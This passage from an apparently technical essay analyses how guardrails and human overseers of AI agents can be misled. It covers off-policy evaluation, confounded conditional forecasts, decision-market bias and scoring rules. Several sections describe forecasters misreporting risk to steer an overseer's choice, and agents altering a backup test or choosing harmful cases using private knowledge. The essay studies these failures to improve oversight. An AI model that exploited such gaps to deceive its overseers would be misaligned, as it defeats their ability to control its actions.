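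The calibration, which came from the logging policy's responses, failed for the unhelpful version, overrating its responses by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking was still correct because these responses were clearly the worst, but an overseer applying a fixed threshold might have been misled. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new policy against 50 to 200 new reference judgments. For an agent whose harms appear after three months, those judgments would come too late.

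Choosing among a model's outputs also weakens overlap. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluated policies that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. On 3,973 mathematics prompts, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces the ratios with a comparison of meanings. The method turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then weights the human-rated responses from the old model so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's responses. It uses these weighted responses to correct scores from a set of small language models. In estimates of how often people would prefer GPT-4 to its opponents, OTROPE's average error was 0.049, compared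 with 0.088 for the doubly robust method and 0.414 for importance sampling, both of which had to use estimated ratios.

OTROPE assumes that the scoring models make similar errors on responses with similar content. That is reasonable for chat but risky for commands, because a small change in wording can greatly change the effect. "Delete logs older than 365 days" and "delete logs older than 36 days" are nearly identical, but only the second removes last quarter's records. Xiang and colleagues also leave multi-turn tasks to future work.

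### Tests on agents that take many steps

Few studies have applied these estimators to language-model agents over whole tasks. The most direct comparison is in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which used four benchmarks covering question answering (HotpotQA), science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. In each, one model produced the log and a differently trained model was the target. To vary the target's quality, the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then ran every version in the real environment to find its true average reward. With half the actions random, the ratios between the two policies' probabilities for a run spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

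The paper's own method, ADWM, learns a world model from the log. The world model predicts a compressed numerical version of the next observation, the target agent chooses an action, and the two alternate until the task ends. ADWM is therefore a form of the direct method that uses rollouts. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true rewards over six comparisons, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one.

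| Estimator | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method, standard version | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Fitted Q evaluation estimates the future reward of each action by working backwards through the records. The standard direct method failed because the team's implementation estimated the logging policy's value and ignored what the target policy would do. The second-best result, from weighted importance sampling, is misleading. Liu and colleagues attribute some of its positive correlations to ties that arose when tiny weights were rounded to zero. The ratio-based estimators did this badly even though they had the logging model's token probabilities, which an overseer would often lack.

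ADWM's lead is large, but the test was fairly easy. In most comparisons, it had to rank five versions of one agent that differed only in how randomly they acted. With so few points, the confidence interval for one of the household comparisons ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A ranking can also be correct when the estimated values are inaccurate, and an overseer with a 5% threshold needs accurate values.

These benchmarks measured task rewards, and rare harms would be much harder to estimate. At an effective sample size of 0.6%, as with the different prompt in the Chatbot Arena test, 10,000 logged runs provide about as much information as 60 runs. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs would appear in about 6% of samples that size. In the rest, importance sampling would estimate the risk as zero or close to it.

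One way to avoid extreme weights is to evaluate a simpler choice than the agent's exact words. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treated the action as a choice of tool and conversational style. It capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them exceeded the cap. The study evaluated one turn at a time and did not claim to measure long-term effects.

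*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the overseer's choices instead of the agent's. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, the paper's system decides at random, with probability one half, whether to review the call before it runs. The probabilities are therefore known exactly, and no hidden factor can influence the choice. The log can be used to evaluate many review policies, such as reviewing every order cancellation.

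Estimating the effect of a single review, with later reviews still random, requires weights of only 2. Evaluating a policy for a whole task is harder, because only one in 1,024 random patterns of reviews across ten tool calls matches a policy of never reviewing. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add assumptions about how the effect of a review varies with the situation. In τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service benchmark, they estimate that reviews improved task success for several kinds of order handling. In ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved.

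This design could also test whether a predictive guardrail is worth using. *Proactive Service Agents* notes that a system that predicts failures well may still reduce overall success, because an intervention can rescue a failing run or ruin one that would have succeeded. Random assignment measures the net effect. But about half of the proposed actions go ahead without review, so an overseer can use the design only where unreviewed mistakes would be tolerable.

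## Why forecasts conditional on an action can misstate its effect

A well-calibrated forecast can still be the wrong number to base a decision on. Suppose the company's backups are sound half the time. Deleting old logs does harm in 1% of cases when the backup is sound and in 40% when it is not. Human overseers check the backup before deciding, and they approve 90% of deletions when it is sound and 10% when it is not.

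Out of 1,000 requests, 500 concern servers with sound backups. The overseers approve 450 of these, and on average 4.5 of those deletions do harm. They approve 50 of the other 500, and 20 of those deletions do harm. In total, 24.5 of the 500 approved deletions do harm, so P(harm | A = delete) is 4.9%. If someone deleted the logs on all 1,000 servers, 5 + 200 = 205 deletions would do harm, so P(harm | do(delete)) is 20.5%.

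A forecaster who learned from the approved deletions would answer 4.9% and pass any calibration test on deletions that the same overseers approve. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow every deletion. If the company replaces the overseers with an agent that never checks backups, the agent's deletions will do harm about four times as often as forecast. The company would eventually notice, but if the agent makes ten deletions a day and audits take three months to reveal the harm, it will have made about 900 deletions by then, some 185 of them harmful.

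The error can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose compressing the logs does harm in 8% of cases, whatever the state of the backups. Deleting the logs looks safer because the conditional forecast of harm is 4.9%, but deletion would cause harm in 20.5% of cases.

### When the two quantities agree

The conditional forecast equals the causal effect if the forecaster knows everything that influenced the choice. Once the forecaster knows that a backup is sound, the overseers' approval adds no information, and the forecast is 1% whether they approved the deletion or someone imposed it. If z stands for the known facts, the overall effect is

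P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, z) P(z),

which here is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.205. The formula weights each kind of server by how common it is among all requests. The misleading 4.9% comes from weighting them by how common they are among approved requests. Strictly, the forecaster needs only the facts that influence both the choice and the result. The records also need overlap, since they could not have supplied the 40% if the overseers had refused every deletion without a sound backup.

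The two quantities also agree if the choice is random. If a coin toss decides each request, about 250 deletions fall on servers with sound backups and 250 on the rest. These deletions do harm 2.5 + 100 = 102.5 times, or 20.5% again. The forecaster does not need to know anything about backups, because a server's chance of deletion does not depend on whether its backup is sound.

### The same error in betting markets

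Markets give traders a reason to look for information, but they do not remove this error. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a deletion does harm and refunds the buyer if the company does not delete. The contract is worth 4.9 cents because only approved deletions count, and 4.9% of those do harm. A trader who knows that the causal effect is 20.5% and pays 20.5 cents loses an average of 15.6 cents on each contract that isn't refunded.

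Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gave an early general account of the problem. In his example, Americans use a market to learn whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. Clinton wins in three of them and Bush in four, and one state in each group ends in an attack. Switching the winner would not change whether an attack occurs in any state, so the causal risk is 2/7 for both candidates. But the market prices imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, so voters who followed them would choose Bush even though electing him would not lower the risk.

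The difference arises because the fate of the North Korean leader is linked to both the election and the attack. Everyone in the story knows the probabilities, so better-informed traders would not remove the difference. Anders_H chose a case with no causal effect because it provides a simple test of any estimator, which should return zero.

As a remedy, he considers running separate markets for each value of the common cause and combining them with the formula above. This works for one factor, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations for each action, and the organisers would have to cancel nearly all of the markets. People may also disagree about which factors matter, or change their minds while the markets are open. A reader replied that the number of quantities needed can stay manageable when few factors influence one another directly, but he was not sure how to get them from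 a market.

### The coin market

Another proposed remedy is to base the decision on market prices alone. Hanson calls this "futarchy" when applied to government. Voters choose the goals, and the government adopts whichever policy market prices indicate would serve those goals best. If only the price determines the choice, it seems no hidden factor could distort it. Anders_H thought an absolute commitment to follow the prices would work in theory.

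A blogger who writes as Dynomight argued in 2025 that it would not, and called the problem a fundamental flaw. His thought experiment has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

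Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point, but a trader who expects the truth about coin B to become public before the market closes should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it, and the trader will get a refund. The refund removes the tails case from the bet, just as the overseers' refusals removed most of the harmful deletions from the record.

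Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site. Under its rules, the nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), traders quickly bid coin B up to 90%. Another user created derivative markets on both coins, hoping to correct the price, but the gap remained.

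Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result and works out what price to expect. He supposes that, with probability α, the market ends up choosing the wrong coin. A buyer of coin B then breaks even at a price of

U = 0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

The price is $1 if α is zero and falls to the correct value of 59 cents if the choice is unrelated to the truth about the coin (α = 50%). Manifold's 90% would correspond to an α of about 14%, although players using play money may have had other reasons for their bids.

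The experiment confirmed that traders would misprice coin B, but not that the market would choose badly. Dynomight reported that prices reflected causal effects when the market closed, because by then everyone knew coin B's type. Following the closing prices gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, much better than always flipping coin A. But it would be a mistake to treat the earlier price of 90 cents as coin B's chance of landing heads.

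Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number does nothing. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If coin B has the higher price until a 1 or a 2 is drawn, its break-even price is 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. So if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

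In that version the loss is only one percentage point, but it could be larger. If coin B had just a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would price it at 62 cents, still above coin A's 60. Half the time, the market would close before the revelation, and the higher price would lead to choosing a 45% chance of heads over a 60% chance.

### Whether the fault is inherent

Hanson agrees that it would be a mistake to take the prices in either version at face value. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and is then used to make the decision. He calls this decision selection bias and reports discussing it in a talk as early as 1999. For the second coin market, he proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. No information would then arrive between the price and the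 choice.

Hanson's earlier blog post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example about whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only that the two possible share values, with and without the dismissal, lie somewhere in an oval on a graph, while the board knows the exact point. On average over the whole oval, dismissal gives the higher share value. But contracts on dismissal pay out only at points where the board dismisses the executive, and contracts on keeping the executive pay out only at the other points. The average share value is higher for the second group of points than for the first, so market prices wrongly favour keeping the executive.

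Hanson built this example as a worst case, and he uses drawings of other correlations to argue that the problem is rare. The drawings show how often the advice would be wrong across the ovals he chose, but they are poor evidence about how often real decision makers know more than the market. In the server example, the problem arises whenever someone checks the backup after the forecast.

He therefore advises the organisers to tell traders what the decision makers know, or to let people with that knowledge trade. The organisers should also announce the time of the decision and measure prices over a short, known period. They should pay more for information just before that period, so that traders do not hold it back.

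Critics who consider the fault inherent can point out that the market refunds bets on refused actions, so no payment depends on what would have happened if the company had taken them. Suppose two traders agree that approved deletions do harm in 4.9% of cases. One believes that the refused deletions would have done harm 36.1% of the time, the true figure in the example, and the other believes 1%. The first trader therefore puts the causal effect of deletion at 20.5% and the second at about 3%, but they expect the same return on every contract and will bid the same price. Changing the size of the payments doesn't help as long as the market refunds all bets on refused deletions.

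A further objection is that traders' knowledge can act as the hidden factor even when prices alone decide. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a good year, with a profit of $10 million, or a bad year, with no profit. It is considering a lavish headquarters that would lose it $1 million. Traders have scattered clues about the coming year, and they expect the market to approve the building in 70% of good years and 30% of bad ones. Expected profit is then 0.7 × $10 million − $1 million = $6 million if the market approves and $3 million if it does not. Prices would favour the building because approval is a sign of a good year.

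This argument is partly circular, since traders' expectations about approval help to produce the prices that cause approval. It also weakens as the market's close approaches. A trader whose own bid would tip the market into approval can't treat that approval as news about what other people know, and will lose money on average by overpaying. How much bias remains when the decision is made therefore depends on how much information is still arriving. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson acknowledges the limits of theory and says he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

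The Manifold newsletter defends futarchy on other grounds, comparing the coin market to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for elected governments but requires someone to rig the system. According to the newsletter, the coin market needs three unusual conditions: exactly known odds, a revelation scheduled before the market closes, and a decision that follows mechanically from the price. The odds don't really need to be known exactly. Knowing them makes the bias easy to calculate, but the bias arises whenever traders expect news before the decision.

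The newsletter gives a counterexample, a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors between a user called Tumbles and Manifold's market. Tumbles fixed his move before each round, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played each option, and Manifold played the option with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3, even though Tumbles could also bet until 12 hours before the end of a round. But a player who chose at random would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter does not present the result as a meaningful test.

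### Committing to some random decisions

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* argues that a market can be made to estimate causal effects. (Under evidential decision theory, or EDT, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome.) The organiser commits in advance to a lottery. In 99.9% of cases, the market refunds every bet, and the organiser may use the prices to decide. In the other 0.1%, the organiser chooses an action at random, and the bets on that action pay out. Traders make or lose money only when the choice is random, so the price of harm from deletion should be 20.5 cents.

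This post is less of a rebuttal than its title suggests, because it replaces the ordinary decision market with one that settles only when the decision is made at random. Dynomight points out in the comments that he had proposed the same remedy, using a 20-sided die. Hanson has described a version with two dice, in which a pair of ones leads to a coin flip about whether to change the policy. All three writers accept that random decisions solve the problem, but they disagree about how serious the problem is without them.

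The bets must settle only on the random decisions, because if they also settle on ordinary ones, a little randomness barely changes the price. Suppose the overseers decide 5% of deletion requests by coin toss and the rest as before. They then approve 88% of deletions with sound backups and 12% of the others, and the harm rate among all approved deletions rises only from 4.9% to about 5.7%.

Random approvals are also more dangerous than random refusals. Hanson therefore suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept. In the server example, that means keeping the logs on 25 of the 500 servers where the overseers had approved deletion. The company would learn what happens when it keeps the logs on servers of that kind, but nothing about deletions on the 500 servers where the overseers refused, where most of the harm would occur. Hanson recognises that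 estimates conditional on accepting a change could still be biased. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

The bad actions caused by the lottery cost an ordinary company little. If the lottery decides 0.1% of requests at random and half of those decisions are deletions, it causes about one additional harm in every 10,000 requests. If each harm costs $50,000, the average cost is about $5 per request. The calculation is different if a single bad action could destroy the company. An organiser can give a terrible option a low weight in the lottery, provided the weight doesn't depend on the prices. But if deletion makes up only 1% of the random decisions, a contract on it pays out once in 100,000 cases, and traders have even less reason to study it.

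Traders must also believe the commitment. If they expect the overseer to step in when the lottery selects a deletion on a server with no backup, the price will reflect only the deletions that the overseer allows, and the original bias will return.

The other cost is liquidity, the money available to trade against. A trader will not spend an hour on research for a 0.1% chance of winning part of a $10,000 subsidy. To match the expected reward from a $10,000 subsidy that is certain to be available, the organiser would have to put up $10 million, which it would get back in 99.9% of cases. The post suggests paying an insurer about $10,010 to supply the $10 million if the lottery selects the market. Since the lotteries for different clients are independent, an insurer with many clients could predict its total payments fairly well.

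Readers of the post doubted that the price would be so low, because money committed to a market cannot earn interest elsewhere. At 5% a year, locking up $10 million for three months costs about $125,000, far more than the original subsidy. The organiser can avoid most of this cost by using an insurer that pays only when the lottery selects a market, but traders still have to guarantee bets 1,000 times their usual size.

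Pooling deals with that more directly. The organiser runs 1,000 markets on different questions and announces that only one, chosen at random, will settle. The same subsidy can then support all 1,000, and traders can use the same money in every market, since they can lose it in only one. The company would need 1,000 questions worth asking, and would still have to carry out the random decision for the one selected.

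Another reader raised the problem of manipulation. A supplier that wants a contract could place a $1 million bet to distort the price. It would get the money back 99.9% of the time, so its expected loss is at most $1,000. Larger subsidies would attract traders willing to bet against the supplier, so its average loss could be as large as in an ordinary market. But a rare large loss may deter it less than a certain small one.

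Nobody can commit someone else to a lottery, so a person who wants to know the effect of being sued by Apple cannot make Apple sue at random. A lottery also shows an action's effect only when people expect the usual policy. If overseers normally refuse deletions on servers with broken backups, staff may leave those backups broken. A random deletion would then do more harm than it would under a policy that gave staff a reason to repair them.

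### What the agent knows and the forecaster does not

An AI agent can cause the same selection without any market. The forecaster may see only the request "delete old logs", while the agent may have read an email about a failed backup, tested whether the logs can be restored, or planned to copy them elsewhere first. These facts affect both the agent's choice and the result, so the forecast depends on how earlier agents used such information.

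The harm from the same deletion command varies widely with the way the agent chooses its servers:

| How the agent chooses servers | Deletions that do harm |
|---|---|
| Only those with sound backups | 1% |
| As the old overseers did | 4.9% |
| Without regard to backups | 20.5% |
| Only those with unsound backups | 40% |

The causal figure of 20.5% is therefore also wrong for some agents. It is too high for a careful agent and too low for one that uses its private knowledge to pick harmful cases. An overseer deciding whether to approve a proposal can legitimately treat the fact that a particular agent made it as evidence. But it is a mistake to use evidence about one agent's choices to judge an agent that chooses differently.

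An overseer can ask whether each fact the forecaster lacks changes what the agent does and whether it changes the result. Backup status changes both, so leaving it out biases the forecast. The random sampling behind a language model's choice of command affects only the choice, so leaving it out does not harm the forecast. An auditor's unannounced plans affect only the result, so leaving them out makes the forecast less certain but does not bias it.

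The most direct remedy is Hanson's advice to share what the decision maker knows. For a language-model agent, that means giving the forecaster the agent's full input, including its instructions, earlier messages and everything it has read. A summary of the last few steps might omit a backup warning from an hour earlier. The full input contains every fact that drove the choice, but a forecaster may still miss the warning in a long record, in which case the bias remains.

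If some facts can't be shared, the overseer can randomise either approvals or actions, depending on the question. Approving or refusing one agent's proposals at random measures the effect of approving them, which includes the effect of how the agent selects them. The result may no longer apply after the agent is updated. Choosing the action itself at random measures its effect across the whole range of servers. In both cases, a forecaster that learns from records needs many random decisions, but a market can produce a price before any have been made, because traders respond to the chance that their bets will settle.

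Hanson's sequence of price, information and decision also occurs in ordinary human review. Suppose a model forecasts the harm from a proposed deletion, and a person then checks the backup and decides whether to approve it. If developers train the model on the results of approved deletions, it learns to forecast 4.9%, which already includes the benefit of the check. A company seeing such low forecasts might conclude that the check is unnecessary. If it removes the check and approves every request, harm rises to 20.5%, even though the forecasts were accurate while the person was checking.

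## Rewarding forecasters whose forecasts decide what is done

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for a forecaster who cannot affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956, requiring that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the predicted event. An overseer who acts on forecasts violates this condition. The forecast helps to determine which action the overseer takes, and therefore which forecasts anyone can check. It may also change the outcome directly, because people react to it. In both cases, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can score higher by misreporting, even if it has no interest in what the overseer does.

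### Scoring only the chosen action

Suppose an overseer can choose plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or plan B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The overseer asks for a forecast of each, takes the plan with the higher forecast, and scores the forecaster by the Brier penalty on that plan's forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the overseer chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the overseer chooses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The overseer's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%, and because nobody tries A, its false forecast is never checked against an outcome.

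This forecaster gains from predictable results, whether good or bad, and B fails reliably. When harm is rare, the same incentive favors the safer action, because an action with a 1% risk has a lower expected loss (0.0099) than one with a 4% risk (0.0384). The incentive is dangerous when one option is almost certain to go wrong. If deleting the logs does harm in 99% of cases and compressing them does harm in 8%, the expected losses are 0.0099 and 0.0736, so the forecaster gains by claiming that compression is riskier.

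Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that changing the scoring rule does not generally solve the problem. They studied the "max" decision rule, which always takes the action whose forecast the overseer likes best, and symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so don't require the overseer to put a value on each one. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that no symmetric rule combined with max can guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal the best action and report honestly on it.

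According to *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy in a market with several experts if the decision maker always chooses the option with the best forecast (the max rule). The paper gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, while one expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, so this expert earns nothing if the manager hires B. If the expert corrects A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for the correction. That reward averages only 0.1² = 0.01 on the Brier scale, but by the expert's own estimates, the manager has hired a developer who is ten percentage points less likely to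 finish on time.

A scoring rule can work for a single forecaster if it takes account of what the overseer wants. Consider a guardrail that refuses any action with a forecast risk above 5%. The forecaster's reward is zero for a refused action and 0.0475 minus the Brier penalty for an allowed one. The 0.0475 is 0.05 × 0.95, the expected penalty for an honest forecast at the threshold. If the true risk is 4%, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.0475 − 0.0384 = 0.0091, which is more than the zero for a refusal. If the true risk is 20%, a report of 5% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.1825, of any report that gets the action allowed. That penalty exceeds 0.0475, so the forecaster does better to report a higher risk and have the action refused.

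The guardrail then makes the right decision, but the forecaster has no reason to distinguish a 6% risk from a 90% one. The forecaster's incentives also depend on the size of the fixed payment. If it were 0.25, the forecaster would earn 0.0675 on average by reporting the 20% risk as 5%. With no fixed payment, it would do best to get every action refused, because it loses nothing when an action is refused.

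### Taking every action some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem by making the decision partly random. The overseer gives every action a positive probability, a condition known as full support, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. If d_a is the probability of action a and E[s_a] is the expected ordinary score for the forecast about a, the forecaster's expected payment is

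Σ d_a × (1/d_a) × E[s_a] = Σ E[s_a].

Dividing each loss by the probability of taking that plan cancels the probability out of the expected loss, so the forecaster cannot gain by changing it. Suppose the overseer takes the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for plan A instead of the honest 0.60 makes the overseer take A only 10% of the time, but each loss on A counts ten times. The expected loss rises by 0.55², to about 0.63. Importance sampling applies the same weighting to past records, while here it is used to set payments.

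Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that a scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every action only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen. If the overseer will never take plan B, two forecasters who disagree only about B expect the same payment for any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report its own belief.

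This is hard to accept in safety decisions, because the overseer must sometimes take actions that are forecast to be harmful. As with the lottery that corrects conditional market prices, an ordinary company may be able to tolerate the harm from a bad action, but no overseer should take that chance with an action that could kill people.

Lowering the probability of a bad action raises the payment due if it is taken. At a probability of one in 1,000, a $10 score becomes a $10,000 payment, and the overseer's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen, Kash and colleagues divide each action's largest possible unscaled payment by the budget to find the lowest probability the overseer can afford to give it. With a largest payment of $100 and a budget of $10,000, every action needs a probability of at least 1%, so an overseer with ten options could take the best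 one at most 91% of the time. No decision rule would fit this budget with more than 100 options, and an agent at a command line has far more.

The scheme also works only if forecasters believe the overseer's commitment, and the paper concedes that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer is not credible. Hudson adds that the amount of training data an AI forecaster would need grows without limit as these probabilities approach zero.

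### Trading securities instead of collecting scores

Under a scoring rule, an expert who makes the market's forecast worse owes money, and the organiser has to collect it. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) avoid the need to collect by having forecasters buy securities. Each security pays out only if the overseer takes a particular action and a particular outcome follows. They prove that forecasters have the same expected payoff as under the scoring rule if a winning security pays $1/φ, where φ is the probability of the action.

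Suppose the overseer deletes the logs with probability 10%, and a security pays $10 if the logs are deleted and the audit fails. If deletion has a 4% chance of making the audit fail, the security is worth 0.1 × 0.04 × $10, or 4 cents. Buyers can lose only the purchase price, so nobody ends up in debt. Traders also don't need to know the action probabilities φ in advance, provided they trust that every action has a nonzero probability.

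These securities have no refunds, unlike the conditional contracts in the coin market described earlier. If traders learned that coin B always lands tails, the organiser would be less likely to flip it, but the payout would rise in proportion, so traders would have no reason to price B above 59 cents before the news. The drawback is that traders take a bigger gamble, since someone who pays 96 cents for a security on "deletion and successful audit" loses the money at least nine times in ten.

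In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested these incentives on simulated learning agents acting as forecasters. The system's task was to choose an urn with mostly red balls from two urns, each containing either two-thirds or one-third red balls. Each learner received private evidence about the urns and revised the previous learner's forecast. With random decisions and scaled scores, the learners soon reported accurately, and the group trained as efficiently as a single learner that received all the evidence. With a deterministic rule, learners manipulated the decisions, but the decisions were often still surprisingly good, so an incentive to mislead doesn't always ruin the decision, at least in a game this simple.

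### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

The overseer needs random decisions only because the payment depends on the outcome of the chosen action. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose paying forecasters to predict a signal that the overseer will see whatever it decides. For the log request, the signal could be the result of a private test of the backup. The overseer would then use the forecasters' predictions of that result to choose the best action without randomizing.

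In their simulation, the signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A forecaster who thinks the action has probability p of success should therefore report

r = 1/3 + p/3.

For plans A and B, this gives 0.533 and 0.367. The overseer can recover p as 3r − 1, but doing so triples any error in r. The signal also weakens the incentive to report p accurately, because misstating p by x changes r by x/3, which raises the expected Brier penalty by x²/9 instead of x².

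An overseer with no signal of its own can get one from an adviser in return for a share of the benefit from the decision, or it can ask two people for their signals and reward them for agreeing, using their answers on earlier tasks to penalise agreement that carries no information. The second arrangement doesn't require an outcome, which would help when an audit is three months away. Wang and Pfeiffer report that simulated forecasters trained with the version in which the overseer has its own signal performed about as well as a Bayesian model with access to everyone's information.

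The method assumes that the signals are independent given the true outcome, that the people who supply them do not collude with the forecasters, and that the overseer knows or can learn how the signals relate to success. The last assumption is the hardest for an overseer of AI to meet. A backup test is weak evidence of whether auditors will ask for the logs, and if the agent can alter the test, the forecasters will be rewarded for predicting the altered result.

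### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also benefits from a particular decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so benefits if the mayor rents it.

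Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and a booking is worth $200 to the forecaster. She pays a penalty of $1,000 × (q − y)², where q is the chance she reports and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 40%, reporting just over 50% raises her expected penalty by about $10 but gains her $200. Boutilier subtracts the forecaster's benefit from her payment, so she receives $200 less whenever the mayor books the hall. Lying then costs her about $10 and gains her nothing. He proves that a payment makes honesty optimal only if it amounts to a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

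The forecaster may refuse to take part on these terms. She might expect the mayor to choose her favourite decision without her forecast, so to guarantee that she takes part, the mayor must pay her enough to leave her at least as well off as that decision would. This is expensive if their interests conflict sharply.

The mayor must also know the size of the benefit. If she knows it only to within a $50 range and deducts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most $50 by lying. Under the penalty above, that gain could still make it worthwhile to misstate the forecast by 22 percentage points, because $1,000 × 0.22² is about $50. To keep the error below one point, the mayor would have to raise the penalty to $500,000 × (q − y)². These errors do less damage than their size suggests, because the forecaster is most tempted to lie near the mayor's threshold, where the two options are about equally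 good for her.

Boutilier assumes that everyone sees the outcome, whatever the decision. That holds for rain, but if an overseer refuses a deletion, no one sees what it would have done. An AI agent that forecasts the effects of its own proposals also has a stake in the decision, and its overseer may have no reliable way to measure that stake.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can gain by misreporting even when there is only one event to predict. Suppose staff put less effort into a project they expect to fail, so that a forecast q makes the true probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8q. The only forecast that remains accurate after people react to it is 0.5, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecast of 0 makes failure 10% likely and has an expected loss of 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.10, as does a forecast of 1, which makes failure 90% likely.

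The expected loss for a forecast q is 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0.5, which is the honest forecast, so any other forecast has a better expected score. The forecaster also has no reason under this score to prefer the forecast that saves the project over the one that ruins it.

A forecast is performative if it influences what it predicts, and self-consistent if it matches the true probability after its release. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine how far the best-scoring report departs from a self-consistent one. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is sometimes not self-consistent, even when the forecast has limited influence and only one report is self-consistent. When they draw the function describing the forecast's influence at random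 from a broad class of smooth functions, a self-consistent report between 0 and 1 almost never has the best score.

For the Brier score with two outcomes, they show that the gap between the best-scoring report q and the resulting probability is at most α|q − 0.5|, where α is the most the probability can change per unit change in the report. Weak influence can still produce a noticeable gap. If the true probability is 0.24 + 0.2q for any report q, the self-consistent report is 30%. The best-scoring report is about 23.3%, which leads to a true probability of 28.7%, so a forecaster maximising its score would understate the risk by more than five percentage points.

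In a simulation with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. These were toy models, so the figure illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size in practice.

Oesterheld and colleagues found a scoring rule that makes the error as small as the overseer likes, but it works only when the event has two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit. The rule is impractical because it makes accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. They describe it as paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee has the same problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In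 *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) reports a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of two-outcome forecasts that includes audits.

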